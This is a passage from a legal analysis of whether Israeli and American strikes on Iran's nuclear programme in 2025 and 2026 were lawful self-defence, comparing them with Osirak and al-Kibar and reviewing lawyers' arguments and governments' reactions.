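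Shea did not call any attack imminent or mention a last window. She relied on more than four decades of Iranian hostility, on past attacks against Israel and American forces, and on the claim that peaceful measures "were exhausted" because Iran would not negotiate in good faith. She gave no evidence that Iran planned to use a nuclear weapon, arguing instead that, given its record, it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that Iran would leave one unused. This extends Schmitt's argument about who should bear the risk to a device that Iran had not built. Shea referred to "a potential nuclear device" and to Iran's "potential development" of a weapon.

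The weak point in the American argument, according to Galbraith, is that a state may use collective self-defence only to help another state that is lawfully defending itself. The American strikes were therefore legal only if Israel had a right to attack Iran's nuclear sites. By 22 June Iranian missiles were landing in Israeli cities, so the United States could perhaps argue that it was defending Israel against them. Schmitt, writing in Articles of War, had considered American help in shooting down the missiles. He wrote that if Israel's attack was unlawful, Iran had a right to respond, and nobody could lawfully defend Israel against that response except where Iran was unlawfully attacking civilians.

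But Shea wrote that the United States had acted "solely against the Iranian nuclear programme", and did not claim that it had bombed Fordow to stop missiles. The phrase was probably meant to show restraint, but it tied the American case to the nuclear threat, and so to whatever right Israel had on 13 June. She also described that day's attack as "the latest stage" of an existing armed conflict, which adopts Israel's main argument and gives her some protection.

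The United States was also under less time pressure than Israel claimed to be. On 19 June Trump said he would decide whether to bomb "within the next two weeks", and he had aircraft and bombs that could reach Fordow when Israel could not. On Schmitt's reasoning, the stronger state has to wait longer, and Trump could have waited for some of those two weeks.

### Where the lawyers disagreed

Tsagourias made the fullest case for legality in Articles of War. He found an imminent attack on the temporal reading and, "even more convincingly", on the contextual one. He cited Grossi's remark about months, Israel's intelligence, the threats, and the series of attacks by Iran and its allies, which he thought a nuclear weapon would make far more dangerous. His argument rests mainly on the gravity of a nuclear strike. The temporal claim is hard to accept, since Grossi was estimating how soon Iran might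 have a weapon rather than when it might attack. The contextual claim is more plausible, but only if the gravity of a harm can make up for weak evidence that anyone has planned it.

Schmitt was more hesitant than Tsagourias. He thought the strike plainly failed the older temporal test, but that under his own test, with each condition read generously, one could make a respectable argument either way. He was most doubtful about the last condition, because talks were planned for 15 June. He could leave the matter open because he treated the first condition generously. If he had held Iran to the "irrevocably committed" standard of his 2003 article, the talks would hardly have mattered.

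For two other lawyers, the decisive point was the lack of evidence that Iran planned to attack. Marko Milanovic wrote within hours of the first bombs that the operation was almost certainly illegal. As Cohen and Shany summarise him in Just Security, he accepts self-defence against an attack that has begun or is imminent, and saw no evidence that Iran intended to attack. Gill reached the same conclusion in his Lieber Institute article, while supposing for argument's sake that a long record of hostility and an effort to acquire nuclear weapons might loosen the timing requirement. Even then, he wrote, the defender needs persuasive evidence that its enemy can attack in the foreseeable future and has taken concrete steps to prepare, and it must have no other way to prevent the attack. He found no open sign of preparations for a nuclear attack and thought the continuing talks counted heavily against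 Israel.

Cohen and Shany's position is perhaps the most telling, because they wanted to defend the operation but agreed with Milanovic that there was good reason to call the strike unlawful if Israel had acted against a future threat that was not imminent. They therefore rested their defence on the ongoing-conflict argument, which Milanovic and Schmitt both rejected for this attack. Israel's government also put that argument first and moved the last-window argument to second place.

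Hardly any of these conclusions depended on the 440.9 kilograms of uranium. Gill noted that experts disagreed about how close Iran was to a usable weapon, but he would have reached the same result if they had all agreed. The lawyers disagreed mainly about whether a declared enemy that is developing a bomb must also be shown to be planning an attack. Only Schmitt seems to have based his conclusion on the timing of the talks. Milanovic and Gill are more persuasive in requiring evidence of a planned attack. Without such a plan, the last window is the last chance to keep Iran from getting the bomb, rather than the last chance to stop an attack, and Sa'ar's letter had described it that way.

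They disagreed about proportionality too. Schmitt, writing three days into the war, thought it self-evident that Israel had chosen its targets to stop a nuclear attack and blunt Iran's response. Gill wrote ten days later, after the American strikes and demands for Iran's "unconditional surrender", and judged the force clearly excessive if the aim was to set back the nuclear program and restart negotiations. Israel's foreign ministry pointed out that Israel had stopped once it judged the threat neutralised. That distinguishes this war from one for conquest, but it does not explain why Israel struck the prison, which had no evident connection with a nuclear attack.

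Gill then asked whether the strikes might be excusable even if illegal. He mentioned the American blockade of Cuba in 1962, NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 and perhaps the raid on al-Kibar as cases that governments had largely tolerated. He argued that in each case there was almost no chance of a negotiated settlement and the attackers used no more force than the emergency required. He doubted that either condition was met in June 2025. His description of al-Kibar is questionable, since Israel had apparently never tried diplomacy there.

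### How governments answered

Iran complained to the Council on the day of the attack. In *Letter dated 13 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative*, Iravani and Araghchi (2025) called the attack aggression and a blatant violation of Article 2(4), and stressed that Natanz was under IAEA inspection. They invoked Article 51 for Iran's response. Sa'ar's letter four days later did not mention that article.

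The Council met that afternoon. According to UN Press' *Meeting in Wake of Israeli Air Strikes on Iran*, Council members largely agreed on the need for de-escalation and diplomacy, but they disagreed about the law. Russia's ambassador called the attack "completely unprovoked" and a gross violation of the Charter (UN News, 2025), and blamed the Western parties to the 2015 agreement for the crisis. Pakistan's ambassador said that Iran had the right to self-defence. Outside the Council, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates strongly condemned Israel, while France, Germany and the United States reaffirmed its right to defend itself.

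Support of this kind is easy to overrate. Every state has a right of self-defence, and a government can affirm Israel's without accepting that the bombing of Natanz was self-defence. By the time many governments spoke, Iran was firing missiles at Israeli cities, and they may have meant Israel's right to defend itself against those. None of the three had to accept that an attack becomes imminent when the last chance to prevent a weapon is about to pass, and Sa'ar had not yet made that argument to the Council when they first spoke. The American position became clearer on 27 June, but Shea did not use the argument either.

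The Council met again on 22 June after the American bombing. Galbraith reports that Council members Algeria, China, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that it was legal, as did Iraq. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called the bombing a "perilous turn". Only Israel clearly supported it, although some other governments said they opposed an Iranian bomb. Danny Danon, the Israeli ambassador, told the meeting that neither his country's operation nor the American one was "a war of choice". In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, the lawyer Federica D'Alessandra countered that the state using force must show that the threat was imminent.

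The Security Council adopted no resolution on either attack. On 28 June Iran's mission to the UN (2025) was still asking the Council to meet its responsibility for peace. The United States joined the other fourteen members in condemning Israel's strike on Osirak in 1981, but in 2025 it was a party to the war and could veto any resolution, so the Council's failure to condemn the strikes is weak evidence of what its members thought of them.

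On 12 June, 19 of the 35 governments on the IAEA's board voted to find that Iran had broken its nuclear obligations, the first such finding in 20 years. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against and 11 countries abstained, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted the text. Israel cited the finding as proof of Iranian deceit, but the same 19 governments had also voted for more talks. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded that the attacks had no legal basis despite the finding, and noted that none of Iran's uranium was of weapons grade.

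On 13 June Grossi told the governors that nobody should attack a nuclear facility under any circumstances. He also recalled that the agency's member states had declared in earlier resolutions that an armed attack on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the Charter. Those resolutions favour Iran less than they first appear to, because Israel could reply that Iran's facilities were not peaceful, and the governors had found on 12 June that the agency could not say whether they were. Grossi's warning covers all nuclear facilities, but it is an official's statement of policy, which states have not accepted as a rule.

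In September 2026 the governors took the step they had postponed and reported Iran to the Security Council. The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* gave the vote as 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China again voted against, this time with Niger. Iran's ambassador to the agency called the resolution a "political tool" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The report came fifteen months after the board made its finding, which Israel had cited within days as a reason for war.

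## The 2026 war on Iran and the claim that imminence was not required

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, this time together from the start. According to *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Khachatryan, 2026), they carried out almost nine hundred strikes in twelve hours and killed Ayatollah Khamenei and much of the senior military command. American officials first said that Iran had been about to attack. Within eight weeks, the State Department was arguing that the United States did not have to show that an attack had been imminent.

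### The first claims of an imminent threat

President Trump said that the United States had faced an imminent threat, and Israel Katz again called his country's attack pre-emptive (Reuters, 2026). Other explanations soon followed. In *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, D'Alessandra (2026) sorted the explanations into humanitarian intervention, regime change and self-defence, and noted that they often conflicted. Human rights monitors counted more than 7,000 people killed in the Iranian government's crackdown on protests, and Trump had promised the protesters help. But the killing had peaked a month before the strikes, and the usual view is that a state may intervene for humanitarian reasons only if the Security Council authorises it, which it had not.

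That left self-defence, and the claim based on Iran's nuclear program was weaker than it had been in June 2025. Trump had said that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" the program. Shortly before the new war, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran was "not enriching right now". Brian Finucane of the International Crisis Group collected these statements in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Just Security, 2026). He also quoted the director of the US National Counterterrorism Center, who resigned on 17 March and wrote that Iran had "posed no imminent threat to our nation".

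Diplomacy had not clearly failed either. The two sides had held three rounds of talks, and the Omani mediators expected technical discussions the following week. Finucane cites reports that the attackers chose their moment because they had a chance to kill Khamenei. That was a window of opportunity, but it was not evidence that he was about to attack.

### Rubio's argument about the coming Israeli strike

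On 2 March Rubio gave a more precise account. "There absolutely was an imminent threat," he told reporters, as ABC News' *Rubio says US struck Iran fearing it would retaliate for Israeli attack* (2026) records. His argument has three premises:

1. Israel was going to attack Iran.
2. Iran would respond by immediately attacking American forces.
3. The United States would suffer more casualties if it waited for that attack than if it struck first.

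Rubio concluded that the United States had acted to defend itself. He had reportedly made a similar case to congressional leaders in secret before the war.

Of the four cases, this one has the strongest claim of imminence on timing. Rubio described an attack with existing missiles that would come almost immediately after an event he believed was close, whereas Blum in 1981 and Sa'ar in 2025 had described enemies that might one day use a weapon they did not yet have. Iran had threatened to retaliate if attacked, and it did. The advocacy group DAWN (2026) wrote that Pentagon officials had told congressional staff on 1 March that Iran was not planning to strike American forces unless Israel attacked first. Critics used this against the administration, but it fits Rubio's account fairly well.

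Eliav Lieblich, an Israeli international lawyer, criticised the argument in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026). His first objection was that it adds uncertainty. A state that strikes first normally has to predict what one adversary will do, but here it has to predict what both its ally and its adversary will do, and someone might talk either of them out of acting. This is a good general reason for caution, but it has little force here because the United States had planned the Israeli strike with Israel for months and hardly had to guess whether Israel would attack.

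That close involvement causes a worse problem. Suppose first that a state has no part in its neighbour's plan and cannot stop it. If the neighbour's target is going to hit back at this bystander too, the bystander would be an innocent victim, because self-defence does not permit attacks on uninvolved states. Iran's strikes on Oman, which had taken no part in the war, were of this kind. Lieblich accepts that such a bystander could, at least in theory, strike first on credible and concrete information, provided the neighbour's attack was lawful. If it was unlawful, he is unsure whether the bystander should act against the state that threatens it or the neighbour that is about to provoke the threat.

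If Israel's strike was unlawful and the United States helped to prepare it, Iran could lawfully respond against American forces, and there is no right of self-defence against lawful self-defence. The American claim also fails the requirement of necessity, because the United States could have withdrawn its help or pressed Israel to call off the attack. As Israel's largest arms supplier, it had plenty of influence. Lieblich similarly remarks that a state in this position is itself a source of the threat it claims to pre-empt.

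But if Israel's strike was lawful, the United States could have joined it in collective self-defence at Israel's request, and would not have needed Rubio's argument. The argument therefore either fails or adds nothing for a state involved in its ally's plans, as the United States was.

An ally's planned strike can therefore make retaliation imminent in time without giving a state that helped plan the strike any right to attack first. Otherwise two allies could create a right of self-defence at will by having one schedule an attack and the other strike to prevent the retaliation. Rubio's argument also covers only part of what the United States did. Protecting American bases would explain strikes on missile launchers, but it does much less to explain an effort to end Iran's nuclear program.

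Trump contradicted Rubio the next day. "I think they were going to attack first," he said, according to *Rubio Spurs Backlash With Latest Rationale for Attacks on Iran*, and he added, "I might have forced Israel's hand." The first remark is a claim of ordinary anticipatory self-defence, for which he offered no evidence. In the second, he came close to admitting that the United States could have prevented the Israeli strike, which Rubio had treated as a given. Rubio then retreated from his explanation, and the administration did not repeat it to the Security Council.

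### The American letter of 10 March

Ten days into the war, Ambassador Michael Waltz wrote to the UN Security Council invoking Article 51 (*Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative*, 2026). He claimed both individual self-defence and the collective self-defence of Israel, and called the operation "the latest stage" of the armed conflict that his government had reported in June 2025.

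Waltz wrote that any analysis of the threat's imminence, gravity and scope "must account for" decades of Iranian conduct, going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. He did not write that Iran had been about to attack. On the contextual reading of imminence, an adversary's record does count, because it bears on how likely another attack is. But Iran's 47-year record already existed in January, so it cannot show why the United States had to act on 28 February.

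Waltz came nearer to the last-window argument in one passage, where he claimed that since June 2025 Iran had "massively expanded" its production of ballistic missiles, to overwhelm air defences in the region and so shield the rebuilding of its nuclear program. A large enough arsenal could deter anyone from bombing an enrichment plant, and so protect it as a mountain over it would. The window would then close when Iran had a certain number of missiles, but Waltz gave neither that number nor a date by which Iran would reach it.

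Finucane, who had helped to draft such letters, objected that Waltz had not identified the armed attack the United States was responding to. Waltz listed attacks by Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis and Iraqi militias without explaining why they should legally count as attacks by Iran. The United States had settled the embassy hostage crisis by agreement, and it had not relied on the events of 1979 even when it fought Iran's navy in 1987 and 1988.

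Some supporters of the war were already moving away from imminence. *America is fighting a war that Iran chose* (2026), an opinion article published in The Washington Post the day after the letter, conceded that the administration might struggle to answer critics on imminence without releasing classified information. Its title and summary instead based the case for war on a long-standing armed conflict.

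### The legal adviser's statement of 21 April

Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the longest American defence of the war in the department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He published it days before 1 May, the deadline for Trump to obtain Congress's approval for the war (Lewis and Zengerle, *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran's 'aggression' over decades*, 2026). Fighting had paused on 8 April under a ceasefire.

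Rubinstein argued that Iran's past attacks had put it in an armed conflict with the United States and Israel by June 2025 at the latest. He counted well over 100 attacks on Americans in Iraq and Syria by Iran's Revolutionary Guards and allied militias between 2021 and 2024, and added Iran's two missile barrages against Israel in 2024.

He then argued that this conflict had never ended. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, holds that a conflict between states ends only with a "general close of military operations" stable enough that people can reasonably discount a return to fighting. Rubinstein wrote that all three countries went on planning for more war after June 2025, so the ceasefire was only a pause. While a conflict continues, he argued, a state need not show before each new operation that an attack is imminent. He wrote that the United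 States "does not rely on a theory of imminence".

He also claimed that a state in an ongoing conflict does not have to reconsider necessity or proportionality, though he thought the United States would satisfy both. Together, these claims would exempt the attack of 28 February from every condition on first strikes.

### Whether an old conflict can excuse a new attack

The argument predates the 2026 war. Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) recalls that Geoffrey Corn, an American scholar of military law, argued in 2023 that the United States and Iran were already in an armed conflict, which would make the imminence of any Iranian attack irrelevant. The argument's best-known theorist was Yoram Dinstein, who had defended the Osirak raid as an operation in a war that began in 1948. Dinstein held that a state has to justify a war of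 self-defence only once, at the outset, and may then continue fighting until the enemy is "utterly crushed".

This is sensible while fighting is continuous. The Allies did not have to prove before each battle of 1944 that Germany was about to attack them again. The hard cases arise when the fighting stops for months or years and one side then resumes it.

Cohen and Shany's defence of Israel's June 2025 attack was narrower than Dinstein's theory. They argued that Israel was resisting an armed attack that Iran was still committing through its substantial involvement in the operations of Hamas, Hezbollah and other groups since October 2023. This argument requires a continuing attack, which can end even while the parties remain enemies. In March 2026 they declined to extend the argument to the new war, writing in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) that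 Israel would find it harder to use. The ceasefire with Iran and the October 2025 agreement with Hamas had ended or sharply reduced the major fighting on every front, and the 2025 strikes had set back the nuclear program.

Schmitt had never accepted the claim that imminence was not required, although he thought Israel could make a respectable last-window case in 2025. He saw no such case in 2026. The Strauss Center's *Iran Strikes* (2026), published four days before the war, quotes his view that any American strike "under the current circumstances" would violate the prohibition on force.

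Finucane answered Rubinstein at length in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026). He mainly argues that Rubinstein confused *jus ad bellum*, the law on when a state may use force, with *jus in bello*, the law on how the parties fight and whom they must protect. *Jus in bello* applies as soon as there is an armed conflict, and on the ICRC's account the capture of a single soldier can be enough to create one. If an armed conflict also removed the need to justify new force, the capture of one soldier could permit a full-scale war.

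The ICRC sets a demanding test for the end of a conflict because civilians and prisoners need protection until the danger has passed. Rubinstein used the same test to extend a government's freedom to bomb. The ICRC avoids the question of who may resort to force, so its guidance cannot support Rubinstein's conclusion.

Finucane's best example is Ukraine, which had been in an armed conflict with Russia since 2014. Nobody would say that this made Russia's 2022 invasion lawful. Rubinstein could reply that Russia was the aggressor in 2014, and that only the side that began by lawfully defending itself may continue fighting. But then the argument depends on who attacked first, and the existence of a conflict does not establish that.

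Finucane found Rubinstein vague on that question. Rubinstein gave different starting dates for the conflicts and always added that they might have begun earlier. Iran's barrage of April 2024 followed an Israeli strike that killed Iranian officials in Damascus. Iran justified the October barrage by Israel's killing of a Hamas official in Tehran and an Iranian general in Lebanon. The militia attacks on American troops support Rubinstein's argument better, but he had to show that Iran was legally responsible for them. He listed no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States after June 2025.

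Rubinstein also relied heavily on Brian Egan, a legal adviser in the Obama administration, who had said in 2016 that a state already lawfully fighting an armed group need not reassess imminence before every action against it. Rubinstein applied this to fighting between states, and extended it from imminence to necessity and proportionality, which Egan had not mentioned. Also in 2016, the American government stated that necessity and proportionality still limit force in an ongoing conflict when it could affect other states' rights. This matters here because bombing Iran plainly affects Iran's rights.

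Another weakness in Rubinstein's account of the ceasefire is his claim that none of the parties had declared the hostilities over. Trump had announced the "Official END" of the twelve-day war, and the State Department had listed it among the wars he had ended. It would be awkward to dismiss these statements as boasts, because Rubinstein wanted readers to treat Iranian threats to destroy Israel as statements of policy and not as slogans.

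There is also a problem under American law, which gives a president 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorised. Finucane points out that if the same conflict had been going on since June 2025, that time had run out long before February.

Kenneth Watkin, a retired Canadian military lawyer, made a more persuasive case for continuity in Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury*. He argued that a ceasefire pauses a conflict without terminating it, and that lawyers who examine each attack by itself miss a campaign that Iran and its allies had waged for decades. This argument has some force, because when a state attacks, stops to rearm and attacks again, its earlier attacks should still count.

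But Watkin rejected Dinstein's theory in favour of the view of Christopher Greenwood and Judith Gardam that necessity and proportionality apply throughout a war. On that view, a defender in an ongoing conflict does not have to prove that another attack is imminent, but it must show that its campaign is needed to end the threat and goes no further. Watkin thought the American case was most open to challenge on this point, because the administration's aims were unclear and kept changing. He asked what had changed since Trump declared the program destroyed, and why regime change, if that was now the aim, was necessary for security. So the most careful defence of the ongoing-conflict argument leaves out Rubinstein's last step, and without that step the attack on 28 February is very hard to defend.

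### What became of the last-window test

The ongoing-conflict argument avoids the last-window test. Under Schmitt's conditions, a state must show that its enemy has committed itself to an attack and that no later strike would work. Under Rubinstein's approach, it must show that the enemy attacked at some point and that the conflict has not ended. It may then strike whenever it chooses, even if a strike a year later would work just as well and the enemy has no plan to attack. The state therefore does not need the evidence that Milanovic and Gill found missing in 2025.

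The argument is narrower in one respect, because a state can use it only if it has an earlier war to resume. A government facing a new rival with a dangerous program would still have to argue about imminence.

Rubinstein kept part of the last-window argument. In a footnote he wrote that "the last effective opportunity" to protect civilians from an Iranian nuclear attack would come before Iran obtained a nuclear weapon and the ability to use it. He also listed the likelihood of other opportunities among the factors that bear on imminence, citing Bethlehem's principles on non-state actors.

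In this footnote, as in Sa'ar's letter, the window closes when the enemy gets the weapon. The footnote does not require evidence of a planned attack, so by Schmitt's test it would permit preventive self-defence. It is also hard to reconcile with the American position on Osirak. Finucane quotes the United States as saying then that a state's "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" is not a sufficient basis for defensive force. Rubinstein would presumably answer that Iran is "self-avowedly hostile", but Iraq in 1981 had also denied Israel's right to exist.

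Israel seems to have kept the two arguments closer together. It called the killing of Khamenei a strike "within the context of an ongoing armed conflict", and Netanyahu claimed that Iran was renewing its nuclear and missile programs at sites Israel would be unable to hit. Cohen and Shany combined these statements into what they considered Israel's strongest case, that Iran's earlier attack was still going on and that its rebuilding presented a "last window of opportunity", but they did not find it convincing.

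### Lawyers' verdicts and governments' responses

Most international lawyers who wrote about the war thought it illegal. In April more than 100 experts based in the United States signed a statement calling the attack a clear violation of the Charter. It was published in *Over 100 international law experts warn*, with an introduction by Dannenbaum, Hamilton and colleagues (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that the signatories found "no evidence that Iran posed an imminent threat" that could support a claim of self-defence.

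Many governments were much milder. Australia and Canada supported the operation within hours, as did Ukraine, Albania and the secretary general of NATO, though Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, later called the operation "inconsistent with international law". Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand did not say whether it was legal, but supported American and Israeli aims or criticised Iran. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said that classifying the events under international law would have "relatively little effect" and that this was not the time to lecture allies. Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the operation did not comply with the rules but called it justified for global security.

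Spain was the first member of the European Union to speak strongly against the attack, and Italy followed. France criticised the attack's legality but blamed Iran for the escalation. China and Russia condemned the attack, while the African Union condemned both it and Iran's reaction. Iran told the Conference on Disarmament that it was the victim of premeditated aggression in breach of Article 2(4).

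Britain at first refused to support American strikes, citing international law. After an attack on its base in Cyprus, it let American forces use British bases for "specific and limited defensive action" against Iranian missile sites that were firing at its allies. Watkin doubted that distinguishing this defensive action from the earlier strikes would keep Britain out of the armed conflict, but the distinction did let the British government defend the Gulf states without endorsing the attack of 28 February.

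The Security Council addressed only Iran's conduct. On 11 March it adopted Resolution 2817 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining, and demanded that Iran stop attacking its Arab neighbours. According to the Qatari foreign ministry's *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (2026), 136 countries co-sponsored it. As in 2025, we can infer little from the Council's silence about the attack on Iran, because the United States has a veto. Governments could also condemn Iran's missile strikes on Qatar whatever they thought of how the war began, because Qatar had not attacked Iran.

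Cohen and Shany called the difference between the lawyers' and the governments' views a "momentous gap". They accepted that loyalty to the United States and hostility to Iran explained part of it, but thought Iran had also lost its standing after its security forces killed thousands of protesters in January and its missiles hit neutral neighbours. They thought many governments treated the attack as "illegal but legitimate", as some had treated NATO's bombing over Kosovo. They also suggested that states which see a threat to their existence may be returning to a nineteenth-century right of self-preservation, and warned that any state could abuse that right.

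According to Watkin, Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton replied that there was no sign of general dissatisfaction with the Charter's rules, and that the attackers could have taken their position to the Security Council or the General Assembly if they thought other states would accept it. Watkin objected that the UN had proved unable or unwilling to deal with Iran. Both can be right, since a government may have given up on the Council and still not want to change the rules on force.

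The friendly governments' statements support Dannenbaum and Hamilton. Merz and his Belgian and Dutch counterparts said that other things mattered more than the law. They did not argue that the attack was self-defence, or that an old conflict had excused it. Their position was political tolerance, and whether that can change a legal rule is a separate question.

### The war in late 2026

On 17 June Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum that was meant to lead to a peace deal. On 7 July Iranian forces struck three tankers off the Omani coast. The United States bombed Iran that night and declared the ceasefire over. Khachatryan argues that a ceasefire ends the armed attack that came before it, so any later force must be justified by a new one, and that bombing a state for breaking a ceasefire is an unlawful reprisal. He makes the same objection to Iran's renewed strikes on Israel. On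 Rubinstein's test the conflict was still ongoing, so the United States needed no new justification for the July bombing.

Khachatryan's rule may be too simple, because a state that uses a truce to prepare its next attack should not benefit from doing so. But Rubinstein's test is too permissive, because enemies who distrust each other keep planning for war during almost any ceasefire. Under his test, the conflict could last for decades, and a state could strike at any point in that time without showing imminence.

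By late November the memorandum had collapsed, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*. The American blockade of Iranian ports, begun on 13 April after talks in Islamabad failed, was still in place. Egypt, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey were trying to revive negotiations, and the Egyptian minister expressed hope in The National's *US and Iran could still reach deal, says Egyptian Foreign Minister* (2026). The Bulgarian news site Actualno reported that the two sides still struck each other occasionally, but that Trump saw no need for another large operation.

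Earlier that month, Trump had called the war almost over militarily but warned that American forces were ready to attack Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz (ETV Bharat, 2026). Under the State Department's argument, he could order that strike without showing that Iran was about to attack or that the chance to destroy the site was about to pass.

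## Whether the four cases changed the law

Under the International Court's account of custom, a strike changes the law only if the attacker claims a legal right and other governments come to accept that claim. By that test, the strikes of 1981, 2007, 2025 and 2026 changed the law only if the attackers made a common claim and other governments increasingly accepted it.

| | 1981, Osirak | 2007, al-Kibar | 2025, Iran | 2026, Iran |
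|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim made | Self-defence against a future nuclear attack | None | Israel: an ongoing war, or else a last window before an attack. United States: collective self-defence of Israel | An imminent threat at first, then an ongoing conflict |
| Closing event named | Reactor start-up, by September | None | Weapon parts ready and scattered, with no date | No dated event; Israel cited rebuilding at sites it could not hit |
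| Evidence shown | Fuel, equipment and Iraqi hostility | None at the time; a CIA video seven months later | 440.9 kg of uranium at 60 per cent, threats, past missile attacks | Past attacks, threats, missile production |
| Peaceful options still open | IAEA inspection due that month | Israel had not told the IAEA or tried diplomacy | Talks due in two days; UN sanctions available until October | Technical talks due the next week |
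| Formal response | Security Council condemned it 15–0; General Assembly called it aggression | Nothing from the Council; later condemnation by the Non-Aligned Movement | No Council resolution; condemnation by the Non-Aligned Movement | No Council resolution on the attack; one against Iran's strikes on its neighbours |
| Practical cost to the attacker | A call for compensation that nobody enforced | None known | Missiles on Israeli cities; inspectors lost track of the uranium | Regional war, shipping disrupted, energy shock |

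The legal claim varies most across the four strikes, all of which Israel took part in. In 1981 Israel said it was forestalling a nuclear attack, in 2007 it said nothing, and in 2025 and 2026 it said it was already at war. The claim to be already at war is the only one it has repeated, and it does not depend on nuclear weapons, because a state could use it equally well to justify bombing an airfield. The event said to close the window for action has also become vaguer as the attacks have grown. In 1981 Blum gave a latest date and Israel bombed one reactor, whereas in 2026 the attackers gave no date and bombed targets across Iran.

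The peaceful options changed much less. In 1981, 2025 and 2026, the next inspection or round of talks was less than a month away. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect notes that Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, announced hours before the 2026 attack that a breakthrough was near. The attackers did not wait to find out whether he was right, though mediators tend to sound hopeful.

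The consequences for the attackers ranged from none in 2007 to a regional war in 2026. Lewis and Zengerle report that the 2026 war was unpopular with Americans, who were paying more for fuel and food. Khachatryan cites a count of 21 attacks on merchant ships from countries outside the war. None of this was a penalty for breaking the law. Iran could do this harm because it had missiles and a coastline on the Strait of Hormuz. Iraq had the support of the whole Security Council in 1981 but did almost no harm to Israel in return.

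### Legal merit or the target's standing

Some Western governments received the 2026 attack on Iran more warmly than the 2025 attack, although its legal case was weaker, which suggests that they did not judge the strikes by legal merit. In 2025 Schmitt had thought Israel's case arguable, and Cohen and Shany had defended it, but none of them could say the same a year later. Rebecca Hamilton, an American international lawyer, collected the governments' statements in Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). In June 2025 Britain told the Council that the United States had acted "to alleviate that threat", and that British forces had taken no part. In February 2026 Britain, France and Germany again stressed that they had not taken part. The Canadian and Australian prime ministers went further, both saying that they supported the United States in "acting to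 prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon".

A target's friends seem to protect it better than its conduct does. Iran's standing had fallen after the January killings of protesters. Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, said that international law "cannot be used to defend or justify a bloody dictatorship like Iran", as Cohen and Shany record in Just Security. Syria was similarly isolated in 2007. Iraq had invaded Iran in September 1980, but in 1981 it had Arab and non-aligned friends and an inspected reactor.

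The attacker's identity also matters, because by 2025 the United States was one of the attackers. Hamilton points out that in the week of the 2026 attack, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and Canada had voted for a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine against Russia. Some critics were inconsistent too. Cohen and Shany note that some states that condemned the 2026 attack had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine when it happened. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of the target's unpopularity and the attacker's power, but either explains the reactions better than legal merit does.

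### The case for an emerging right

A right of forcible counterproliferation would let a state use force to keep another from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, whether or not an attack was imminent. Joyner argued in Arms Control Law in 2013 that such a right was probably emerging. With the two wars on Iran added, his case is stronger than it was then:

1. States that can destroy foreign weapons programs have done so repeatedly.
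2. Other states have condemned them less over time.
3. Several governments have now openly endorsed such a strike.

A defender of the right would conclude that customary law is coming to permit these strikes.

States have attacked weapons programs in more than these four cases. Magi adds the 1998 American missile strike on a factory in Sudan, which the United States accused of making chemical weapons for al-Qaeda, and the 2018 bombing of Syrian chemical weapons sites by the United States, Britain and France. But Israel or the United States took part in all these operations. Joyner compares such attacks to satellite launches, which few states can carry out either, but the comparison is weak because a satellite does little to the countries it passes over. Magi argues that every state has a legal interest in the ban on force, so all states' practice counts, including that of states that could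 never bomb a reactor abroad but could be bombed themselves.

She also counts strikes that did not happen as evidence. When North Korea tested intercontinental missiles, the United States said every option was on the table but did not attack. This is weaker evidence than she suggests, because a government may believe it has a right to strike and still hold back for fear of retaliation. She also cited Israel's restraint towards Iran, which ended in 2025.

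Condemnation has weakened, but mostly in the Security Council and among Western governments. In 2025 and 2026 the American veto would have blocked any resolution against the attackers. Elsewhere, condemnation has changed much less. Magi records that the Non-Aligned Movement had already condemned the al-Kibar raid at a summit in 2009, three years before its Tehran document. In June 2025 its 120 members "categorically" condemned Israel's attack on Iran, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Striking Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, an open letter by international lawyers. BRICS, whose eleven members include Brazil, China, India, Russia and Iran itself, called the strikes a violation of international law at its July summit, although its leaders named neither attacker, according to The Times of Israel's *BRICS forum, in Brazil, condemns US, Israeli airstrikes on Iran* (2025). An earlier BRICS statement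 also cited the UN Charter (The Wire, 2025).

Joyner dismisses the Non-Aligned Movement's condemnations as verdicts on Israel, but that cannot fully explain them, since the Movement also condemned the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The claim that condemnation is weakening looks stronger for 2026. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, few Security Council members condemned the February attack as they did Iran's retaliation. Condemnation therefore fell most clearly in a case where the legal argument was among the weakest.

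The Canadian and Australian statements are the best evidence for the right, because both prime ministers gave preventing an Iranian bomb as a reason for their support. But Canada's prime minister, Carney, later called the operation inconsistent with international law, so his support cannot be read as a legal view. Australia's prime minister, Albanese, gave no legal ground in the sentence Hamilton quotes.

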